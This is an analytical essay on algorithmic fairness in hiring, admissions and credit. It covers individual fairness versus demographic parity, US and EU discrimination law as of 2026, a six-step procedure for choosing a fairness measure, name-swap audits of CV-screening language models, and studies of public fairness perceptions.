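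Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. Under the Lipschitz condition, two people are enough to show a failure, given the metric and the probability the model assigned to each. In this example, the woman with 0.2 could point to one man with the same record and a score of 0.9.

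No pair of applicants can prove a breach of demographic parity. To show that a college admits 18% of one group and 42% of the other, an auditor needs the decisions for everyone. If the claim also covers future applicants, even a full year's decisions provide only statistical evidence.

Ben-David and colleagues also want individual measures to distinguish better treatment from worse, for example by ranking the possible decisions. The Lipschitz condition does not make this distinction. The violation is the same for the man who lost his interview and the equally qualified woman who got one, although only he has grounds for complaint.

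This difference between the families affects who can prove a complaint and how, but it doesn't make their demands incompatible. Ben-David and colleagues themselves adapt individual measures to show how harm is spread across subgroups, while keeping the evidence for each person. An organisation could use such a measure both to find that women suffer most of the harm and to tell a particular woman what went wrong in her case.

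Some of the remaining conflict may come from expecting too much of any single measure. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher objects that auditors treat each criterion as necessary for fairness, while people who train models treat it as sufficient. If the criteria are evidence instead, a system can pass one and fail another without contradiction. The college's 12.5-point gap would then be a reason to re-examine its estimate of 50 points for disadvantage, though the estimate might turn out to be right.

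## What discrimination law allows

American courts have dealt with a similar pair of demands since the 1970s. One forbids disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The other forbids disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without a good enough justification.

Disparate treatment and disparate impact only loosely resemble individual fairness and demographic parity, respectively. The man who lost his interview in Binns's example would allege disparate treatment, but he would have to show that the employer rejected him because of his sex. An employer who chooses between two identical men on a whim violates the Lipschitz condition without committing disparate treatment. A disparate impact claim starts with a gap in selection rates, as a parity audit does, but the gap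 alone does not establish liability.

The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

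Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes as follows:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
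3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Title VII states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct a statistical imbalance, so it doesn't require demographic parity. An employer with a 30-point gap in selection rates between groups can be within the law if its test predicts performance well and nobody can find an equally good alternative with a smaller gap.

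### Separate cut-offs and added points

The 1991 amendments also added section 703(l), which forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to race-norming. For years the federal employment service had reported applicants' results on an aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group, which treats people with the same rank in their groups as equally good.

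The ban therefore covers separate cut-offs, the 100-point adjustment and the correction to a shared distribution when an employer applies them to test scores. Its text has no exception for an employer who can prove that a test understates one group's ability. It is less clear whether a score that a model computes from a CV counts as a test result, but the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply to it.

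Physical tests are a partial exception. The FBI once required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and a man who managed 29 sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that different minimums can be lawful if they require the same level of fitness from both sexes. Such a standard is close to a group-adjusted metric, although it adjusts for physiological differences rather than past injustice.

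The Supreme Court has also allowed some voluntary preferences outside test scoring. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it upheld a California county's decision to promote a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75, under a plan that counted sex as one factor. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that this line of cases may no longer be good law because of later rulings.

In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a college admissions policy that automatically gave minority applicants 20 extra points. In 2023 it ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A public college, or a private one that takes federal money, can't add 100 points to an applicant's score because of race. It may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, as long as it credits the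 person's own experience or qualities. This approach is closer to individual justice than to demographic parity or individual fairness.

A credit for attending a badly funded school doesn't classify anyone by race, but the motive for it may matter. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It relies partly on Justice Alito's 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's decision not to review a selective school's admissions policy, which an appeals court had upheld. A college that gives the credit because bad schooling lowers scores has a stronger legal position than one that chose the credit to equalise selection rates.

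### Throwing out the results

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had tested firefighters for promotion, then discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city had eight lieutenant vacancies, and the ten people eligible for them were all white.

The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well. The city could have justified it only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact, and unequal pass rates were not enough. The Court reasoned that if section 703(l) forbids an employer to rescore a test by race, an employer also may not take the larger step of discarding the test to get a better racial mix. But it added that before giving a test, an employer may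 consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

Timing therefore matters for a hiring model too. An employer who compares several designs before anyone applies is in a better legal position than one who overrides the results once specific people stand to lose. A man who sues doesn't face a heavier burden than a woman would, because in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court rejected the extra requirements that some appeals courts had imposed on plaintiffs from majority groups.

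### Models trained for parity without access to group

A model that uses sex in training but not in its decisions may not avoid these problems, even though it applies one rule to everybody. Lipton and colleagues conclude from a hiring example that such a model still treats people by group, only indirectly. In their example, some experienced women with short hair were not hired because the model favoured long hair.

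*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) restates the critique with an example from graduate admissions. A model reaches parity by favouring applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. A woman who wants to study machine learning then has worse odds of admission because other women avoided it. Future applicants may notice and choose their subfields accordingly, which could deepen the original imbalance.

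Lipton and colleagues prefer an open difference in treatment, through separate cut-offs, to a hidden one. Their argument about who gets hurt is persuasive, but in American hiring their remedy conflicts with section 703(l), at least for tests. The group-blind model isn't clearly lawful either, because its designer chose the parity goal with group in mind. The short-haired woman would struggle to find a legal claim, because the model treated her no worse than a man with the same record and the rule that led to her rejection helps women on average.

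Using group membership can also make a model more accurate. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) recommends, in some cases, letting an algorithm use race as the best way to reduce the effects of biased data. If the clerks' leniency in the bank example made men's records look better than they were, a model that used sex could learn this from repayment data, while one that didn't would score some women too low. But American lending rules forbid creditors from using sex in a credit score, even to correct for biased data.

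### Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

Under the third step of a disparate impact claim, one option is to choose a less discriminatory model, which needs no adjustment by group. Many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people and groups, which researchers call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, as a result, a model with a disparate impact will almost always have a less discriminatory alternative.

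Such an alternative is hard to define. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out that a plaintiff could always construct a rule that looks perfect on existing data. The rule would select only the people in the firm's old data who turned out well, plus everyone who has applied since. It would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no gap on the second, but it would be useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore ask whether a court could reasonably expect the alternative to be at least as accurate on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller gap among them.

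They also oppose judging a firm by its later results. Suppose two models looked identical before launch, the firm chose one arbitrarily, and the other turns out to have a smaller gap. The later data are a good reason to switch, but in their view they don't show that the firm did anything wrong.

A firm might object that accuracy and parity conflict whenever base rates differ. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true. Let a rule's utility be its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the weight the firm gives to false positives. If group 1 has the higher base rate and lotteries are possible, a rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists if and only if the current utility is no higher than

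U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (base rate of group 1 − base rate of group 2).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not do well. In the earlier example of an employer with 100 men and 100 women, 60 of the men and 40 of the women would do well. With λ = 1, U* is 0.8. An employer with perfect foresight would invite only the 100 people who would do well, and could close the gap by leaving out 20 of the men, which lowers the true positive rate to 0.8. The actual system invited 80% of the people who would do well and 20% of the others, for a utility of 0.6, so in principle it could have reached parity without losing utility.

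The formula shows only what is possible in principle, because it assumes that someone could pick out the right people. The bank that knew only the number of late payments could not do this. It expected 101 of its 110 borrowers to repay, and any other choice of 110 applicants from the same records would have done worse. To find an equally good alternative, it would have needed more information, such as income. Laufer and colleagues accept that a reasonable model may not be able to achieve every combination the formula permits.

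They also prove that checking whether a better alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close as it liked to the smallest possible gap. If the law requires only alternatives that are significantly better, the difficulty of finding the best one is a weak defense.

In a practical test, they trained 10,000 slightly different models of each type, drew 100 at a time, and kept the one with the smallest gap on separate data. The table compares that model's performance on new data from Adult with the average of the 100.

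| Model and source of variation | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | How often it had the smallest gap of the 100 on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seed | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

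The search made no significant difference on German Credit, where the gap was small to begin with. The gains on Adult are real but modest, and the logistic regression lost some utility in reducing the gap, so a court might not consider it equally effective. The last column shows that with random forests, the firm usually rejected some model that would have had a smaller gap, even though it searched in good faith. This could be a problem in litigation, so Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing firms for having considered and rejected such models.

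None of these models used the protected attribute, so two people with identical records always got the same result. Someone may still lose a loan because the firm chose one accurate model over another, and if the firm chose it because of the racial gap, the argument about motive applies again. But the Office of Legal Counsel itself keeps the third step, under which an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial gap. An employer can't identify that alternative without comparing outcomes by race. The argument about motive is therefore consistent with the third step only if it is sometimes lawful to choose between equally good models because of their racial gaps. The remark in *Ricci* about designing tests also suggests this.

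### American enforcement in late 2026

Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims about employment, but federal agencies have largely stopped bringing them. Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 made it national policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as the law firm Seyfarth Shaw notes in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). An executive order directs agencies but doesn't repeal statutes.

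Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, according to McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025). The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists similar rules from the departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor between May and July 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports one from the Education Department in July. Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI, so these changes are easier to defend than changes to employment law. Unequal outcomes can still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination under the Justice Department's rule, as National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact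 Liability* explains.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office argues that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers into decisions based on race. It would let employers defend any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative is just as effective and no more costly.

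This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs* because the opinion treats aptitude tests and high school requirements as presumptively job related, and the Supreme Court rejected those same requirements in 1971. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the facts of *Griggs* suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination, and that newer rulings, including one on voting rights in 2026, call for a narrower test. Courts may come to agree, but the opinion binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

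The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action effective July 6, 2026, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices. The 80 percent rule comes from guidelines of that era, which were still in force in June. Seyfarth Shaw describes a lawsuit over the EEOC's policy of closing disparate impact complaints and expects private plaintiffs to pursue cases about hiring software.

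In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Two civil society groups sued on October 29, 2026 over the Bureau's removal or narrowing of three protections in that regulation, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing them. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact enforcement in August.

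Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the difficult choice employers now face about whether to keep measuring selection rates. An employer needs these measurements to anticipate a private lawsuit, but they also create a record that it looked at race.

### Europe

European Union law makes the same basic distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. No one has to prove intent. The necessity requirement makes alternatives relevant, because an employer can hardly call a model necessary if an equally accurate one has a much smaller gap between groups.

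The Court of Justice has also ruled on how far a public employer may go in preferring women where they are underrepresented.

| Case | Rule at issue | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Bremen automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | North Rhine-Westphalia did the same, unless reasons specific to the man tilted the balance | Lawful, if every candidate gets an objective individual assessment |
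| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | Sweden preferred a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man, unless the difference was too great | Unlawful |

If the college's places were public jobs, group A were women and group B were men, the parity rule with 60 places would automatically give women priority over men with the same score, as in *Kalanke*. To satisfy *Marschall*, the employer would have to consider each man's own circumstances, which a fixed cut-off in software doesn't do. With 80 places, the rule would select women with scores of 1300 over men with scores of 1400, which conflicts with *Abrahamsson*.

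Individual fairness on a raw metric forbids all of these preferences. European law is more permissive when candidates are equally qualified. In *Marschall*, the Court accepted that prejudice and stereotypes can leave a woman with worse prospects than an equally qualified man. It treated this as a reason to prefer her in a tie, but not to credit her with higher qualifications. An employer who thinks a test understates women's ability would do better to change the test for everyone than to add points to women's scores.

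Checking for bias requires data on group membership, and European data protection law restricts the processing of data on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion and health. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit tools. They may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, so anyone relying on it should check for later amendments.

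Sex is not one of the specially restricted categories of personal data, so an audit of hiring rates for women and men needs only an ordinary legal basis for using that data. The exception for ethnic origin and the other restricted categories concerns the handling of data, and doesn't authorise a provider to set different cut-offs for two groups after an audit finds a gap.

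## How to choose between the measures in practice

Binns ends his paper with questions about the purpose of the system, the origin of the data and the kind of unfairness at issue. An organisation has to answer these whichever family of measures it prefers. Elsewhere he asks who may settle such matters, and whether an algorithm should be making the decision at all. These questions can be arranged into a six-step procedure, with the choice of measure as the fifth step.

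Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 60 interviews with the employer in his opening example, who ranks them by their marks in a skills test.

| Rule | Men invited | Women invited |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, at 81 marks | 38 | 22 |
| Parity, with cut-offs of 83 for men and 80 for women | 30 | 30 |

The rejected man scored 82, and the woman he compares himself to scored 80. The parity rule in effect adds three marks to every woman's score, so the employer has to find out whether it can justify that addition.

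### Step 1: what the decision is for

An employer who needs new hires to do the job from the first day looks for different qualities than one who plans to train them for a year. Interviews with supervisors and people who do the work help establish which tasks matter.

The outcome a model predicts also needs checking. Anderson and Visweswaran, in *Algorithmic individual fairness and healthcare* (2025), mention an algorithm that predicted patients' health needs but was racially biased because it was trained on their medical costs. An employer who trains a model on past promotion decisions runs a similar risk.

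If the managers can't agree on what makes a good employee, they have no basis for calling two applicants similar. They could instead use a narrower outcome they can all defend, such as performance on a work sample. If the employer also wants a certain mix of staff for its own sake, this is the time to write that down, because comparing two applicants won't capture that goal.

### Step 2: how the records came about

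For each feature, the employer should ask who recorded it and whether it means the same thing for everyone. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MELD, a score that helps decide who gets a liver transplant. It uses creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Women typically have less of it than men, so the score underestimates their kidney problems and lowers their chance of a transplant, which doctors can establish without first agreeing on a theory of justice.

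The equivalent for a hiring test is a validity study by group, which compares marks with later performance for men and women separately. If women hired with 80 marks do as well as men hired with 83, the test understates women's ability by about three marks. However, the employer sees only how the people it hired performed, and the supervisors who rated them may share the test's bias. The employer would also need about 290 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80%.

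Most employers don't hire that many people for one job, but they can ask the test's publisher for results from other firms or give the same applicants a second kind of test. If the gap mostly disappears on a work sample, the employer has reason to suspect the original test. An employer with no evidence should record the test's accuracy as unknown. Many organisations instead treat a lack of evidence of bias as evidence of accuracy, and so use the raw metric without deciding to.

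### Step 3: what injustice the records may carry

Accurate records can still reflect unfair circumstances. Interviews with applicants, including those who dropped out, may reveal causes that nobody at the firm had considered, such as test sessions held in the evening, when many women are looking after children.

Causal analysis can then estimate how much each cause contributes. Suppose the employer assigns applicants to morning and evening sessions at random. If women average three marks less than men in the evening and one mark less in the morning, the evening session accounts for two of the three marks. The analysis can't settle whether the remaining mark is unjust, because that depends on what the employer thinks people are responsible for.

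When nobody can estimate the causes, it helps to work out how many people the uncertainty affects. With any credit between zero and three marks, the same 52 applicants get interviews and the same 132 do not. The dispute concerns only the other 16 applicants, eight men with 81 or 82 marks and eight women with 80.

Binns adds that people who find an unjust cause should ask how to change it, instead of "papering over" it by adjusting the model. Here the employer could move the test to the morning.

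### Step 4: who has the authority to settle it

Neither the data scientist who builds the model nor the firm that sells it should set the credit alone. Someone has to be answerable for the credit and give written reasons for it. Where a statute, collective agreement or company policy already assigns that responsibility, the employer should follow it. Otherwise, the employer needs to consult the people affected before anyone knows who will gain.

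Consultation may not produce agreement. *EARN Fairness* (2024) presents a way of explaining fairness measures to stakeholders, asking which they prefer and negotiating a choice. One participant liked individual fairness because "you're looking at the individual themselves". Others preferred to protect a single characteristic, or combinations such as age and gender. The employer therefore has to decide in advance how to settle disagreements, for example by a vote or a named director's decision.

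If nobody has a recognised right to decide, the employer can still comply with the law and set any further adjustment to expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

### Step 5: which measure fits the answer

Under Binns's pairings, a benign gap calls for a raw metric or equal calibration, and an unjust gap calls for a group-adjusted metric or demographic parity. A partly unjust gap calls for giving partial credit and tolerating some difference in selection rates. Some of these options may be illegal. For example, American law forbids employers to adjust test results by sex.

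The evidence from the earlier steps helps decide between the individual and the group version. If the evidence concerns a circumstance the employer can record, such as a career break, an individual fairness metric can credit everyone who had one. If it concerns only the average difference between men and women, a group measure makes the same assumption more explicitly than an individual metric would, and is easier to check.

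A demographic parity target means very little for a very small group. The employer in Binns's example found that non-binary applicants also did worse than men. If only four of them apply, one decision changes their selection rate by 25 percentage points. Comparing each of them with the most similar applicants would be more informative.

An employer without records of sex or ethnicity can't measure demographic parity. It could ask applicants to state their group on a voluntary form that decision-makers don't see, although those who answer may differ from those who don't.

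### Step 6: whether to use a model at all

This step comes last because the earlier steps may show that the employer can't justify any measure. The employer should give up the model if the job calls for judging each person's circumstances in full, if a wrong decision would do serious and lasting harm while the causes of the gap remain unknown, or if nobody can legitimately take responsibility for the assumptions.

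Human interviewers need testing too, because they may treat similar applicants less consistently than the model does. The employer can run the model for one hiring round without using its output, then compare the model's decisions with the interviewers'. An employer without the resources for this trial probably won't have the resources to monitor the model once it is in use.

### What to tell the rejected man

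**If the records are biased,** the employer can tell him that the test understates women's ability by about three marks, so her 80 was equivalent to 83 and he was slightly behind. He is entitled to see the evidence for that figure, because a credit of only one mark would put her at 81 and leave him ahead. Even if the evidence is sound, he may have a legal claim because the employer changed the cut-offs according to sex. The employer would do better to replace the test before the next round.

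**If the differences are benign,** and the employer had no other aim that justified parity, his complaint is right. He deserves an interview, and so do the other seven men who lost one. The employer should add these interviews rather than withdraw the women's, because the women did nothing wrong. But if a person's mark typically varies by three points between sittings, 82 and 80 are practically the same result, and he could claim only the same chance as the woman.

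**If nobody knows what the marks are worth,** the employer should say so. It has no grounds for telling either candidate that they were less qualified. Interviews cost little compared with jobs, so it can invite everyone who would qualify under either assumption. That means interviewing 38 men and 30 women, eight more people than planned. Where separate cut-offs are unlawful, it can lower the cut-off to 80 for everyone. If that brings in another five men, it will hold 73 interviews. The results will also provide some of the missing evidence about the marks.

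Where the number of places is fixed, the employer could give the 52 undisputed applicants their places and draw lots among the other 16 for the remaining eight. He would have a 50% chance, and on average 34 men and 26 women would be invited. It is a compromise, because a woman with 82 marks would be sure of a place and he would not. (It also depends on sex, so it has the same legal problem as separate cut-offs.)

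### Two measurements to take in every case

Whichever target the employer chooses, it should measure both the selection rates and the treatment of near-identical pairs. A pair might be a man and a woman whose marks differ by at most one, or an application and a copy with only the sex changed. Comparing pairs on the raw records shows how much credit the system gives in practice, without committing the employer to a raw metric.

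| | Pairs treated alike | Pairs treated differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection rates close** | No sign of a problem in these records, though small subgroups may still lose out | The system favours one group among similar applicants; check whether anyone decided on that credit and has evidence for it |
| **Selection rates apart** | The gap comes from differences in the records; return to steps 2 and 3 | If the group with the lower rate also loses within pairs, the system adds to its disadvantage; if it wins within pairs, the system corrects only part of the gap |

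The single cut-off belongs in the lower left cell and the parity rule in the upper right. An employer would need to check both selection rates and pairs of applicants to find the problems with both rules, because the parity rule passes the first check and the single cut-off passes the second.

Both measurements need a margin of error. The single cut-off gives selection rates of 38% and 22%, a gap of 16 points. With only 100 applicants of each sex, that figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way as an estimate of the gap in future rounds. A hard cut-off will also separate some near-identical people whatever their sex, so the employer should count how often only the man in a near-identical pair is selected and how often only the woman is. Only an imbalance between these counts is evidence that sex affects selection.

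### Testing a language model that screens applicants

Employers can apply both tests to a language model that reads CVs. Changing only the name on a CV tests similar treatment. Suppose an auditor submits 500 CVs, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model gives both copies the same result in 470 cases, accepts only the man's copy in 22 and only the woman's in 8.

In this audit, the name changed the result for 30 of the 500 CVs, or 6%. Of those changes, 22 went in one direction and eight in the other, so the selection rates differ by 14 in 500, or 2.8 percentage points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about once in 60 audits.

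Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so the auditor should first submit some CVs twice without changing them. If 5% of the results change anyway, most of the 30 cases are noise, although noise alone wouldn't explain why men did better so much more often.

A swap audit gives the men and the women the same CVs, so any gap in their selection rates must come from chance or from how the model treats names. Real applicants have different CVs, so a model could show no gap in the audit and still select 38% of the men and 22% of the women who apply. The employer therefore also has to compare selection rates in its own applicant pool.

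Swapping names may miss part of the problem, because models can infer a person's background from other details. In the two 2026 audits mentioned earlier, Tan and colleagues found that changing details such as languages on résumés for jobs in Singapore affected the results, while Chen and Xiao estimated that any common difference in suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100.

A difference that small can change a decision only for someone very near the cut-off. If 3% of applicants fall within each one-point band near the cut-off, a shift of 0.13 points would affect about four applicants in 1,000. The finding is reassuring about the average effect in those models, but the effect could still be larger for particular people.

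Designing such an audit requires deciding who counts as similar. Almost everyone agrees that a name is irrelevant to a job, but a second language may be useful in some jobs in Singapore. An auditor who changes the languages on a résumé and expects the same score has set the distance between the two versions to 0. An employer who disagrees is disputing the similarity metric, and should do so before seeing the results.

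### What people say they prefer

Early evidence about how people judge fairness favoured demographic parity. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed American crowdworkers pairs of algorithms that made predictions about ten people, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. Each participant answered up to 20 questions, and a program identified which of four group measures best matched their answers. Demographic parity was the best match for 80 of 100 participants when the algorithms predicted crime, and for 73 of 100 when they predicted skin cancer.

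The experiment didn't offer individual fairness as an option. Both algorithms in each pair were equally accurate, so people could favour parity without giving up accuracy. When the researchers showed a smaller sample the disparities on each measure, parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer.

A study of hiring found almost the opposite. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) had 837 Americans choose 20 times between two job-matching models. Participants could see each applicant's race, level of expertise and actual hiring result. According to the analysis, 745 people (89%) gave no particular weight to any fairness measure, and only 22 prioritized equal selection rates.

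The wording of the questions probably explains much of the contrast, since one study asked which algorithm was more discriminatory and the other asked which model was better. The second study's method is also weak for this purpose. It estimated seven preferences from 20 choices, and the models in each pair disagreed about only two of the ten applicants. Its "individual fairness" measure was the share of all applicants who were both highly qualified and selected, which doesn't compare similar people.

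*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) tested a case closer to the rejected man's complaint. Of its 1,193 American participants, 598 read about an algorithm that recommends applicants for interviews, and the rest read about bail decisions. In one version, similar applicants had the same chance of being recommended whatever their group. In others, the algorithm favoured either historically marginalised or historically privileged groups among similarly qualified people.

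On average, participants rated equal treatment above favouring either privileged or marginalised groups. Liberals and conservatives both approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated this about as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives considered it as unfair as favouring the privileged. These results don't show that the public rejects group-adjusted metrics, because participants read that the applicants were similarly qualified. An employer who corrects for a test's bias against women believes that they are better qualified than their marks suggest, and participants didn't rate that case.

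Beliefs about causes seem to affect judgements. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) told 85 people, most with some technical background, how accurately separate models detected cancer in two racial groups. In one example, the separate models were 88% and 78% accurate. Participants then rated three possible joint models, which were 88% accurate for both groups, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other.

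When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal results. When the separate models differed in accuracy, the unequal joint model got the highest average ratings, even though the first option would have helped one group without harming the other. The joint model's lead was clearest when the group with better results had less training data, which suggests that the other group's cases were harder to diagnose. When the group with better results also had more data, the differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

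These answers fit Binns's view that people judge a disparity by its source. But the study tested equal accuracy rather than equal selection rates, and only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey met the inclusion criteria. Participants may also have treated the original figures as a baseline that any new model should preserve.

The employer can use these studies to predict which explanations people will find hard to accept, but not to decide which measure to use. A rejected applicant is likely to object to a preference between equally qualified applicants, so if the employer's real reason is that the test is inaccurate, it should say so.

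### What researchers use in health care

Health research mainly uses group measures. Liu and colleagues examined 467 papers on fairness in clinical AI and found that 435 (93.1%) used group fairness and 20 (4.3%) used individual fairness. Most of the group measures compared how well a model performed in each group. Demographic parity and similar measures appeared in 134 papers.

Anderson and Visweswaran searched four databases for work on individual fairness in health care and other fields, published from 2013 to November 2024. They found 2,498 records, added seven articles by hand and kept 32. Seven of the 32 were published in 2022, seven in 2023 and only two in 2024. Applications to health care remained rare.

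Ten of the 32 articles defined similarity by comparing a person with a hypothetical version of themselves from another group, much as a name swap does. Six learned a measure of similarity from data. Twenty-one built fairness into model training, and only one corrected a finished model's output. A hospital that buys its software usually can't retrain it, so most of these methods would be of little use to it.

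These are counts of publications, and hospitals may behave differently. But Benítez-Peña and colleagues report that individual fairness is also underused in deployed systems, and they attribute its rarity in applied work to the difficulty of specifying a metric. Testing near-identical pairs avoids much of this difficulty because people only have to agree that a few pairs are alike.

### The case for a dial

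Some researchers would use fewer than six steps. They would train models with different weights on group and individual fairness, plot the results and let the organisation choose a point on the curve, as Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe.

A compromise lets an employer hire this year, without waiting for a causal study that may take several years. People can also accept the same compromise for different reasons. Lima and colleagues' results suggest that agreement on causes may be hard to reach. Some of their participants read that companies had long refused to hire people from marginalised groups, and this had no significant effect on their ratings of any of the algorithms.

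But the curve doesn't show which weight to choose, and the rejected man is unlikely to accept "we set the weight to 0.4" as a reason. Adjusting the weight also treats every cause of the gap alike. If the evening test session causes most of the gap, an employer who settles for a partial correction may keep a bad test for years instead of changing the time.

The two approaches work better together. The employer can first discard any setting that another beats on accuracy and on both kinds of fairness, which doesn't require a view about causes. To choose among the rest, each member of the hiring committee can state how many marks too few they think the test gives women, and why. If the three members say zero, one and three, and each prefers a credit closer to their own estimate, a credit of one mark beats any other in a majority vote. The man with 82 marks then ranks ahead of the woman with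 80, and the committee can tell him how it chose the credit.
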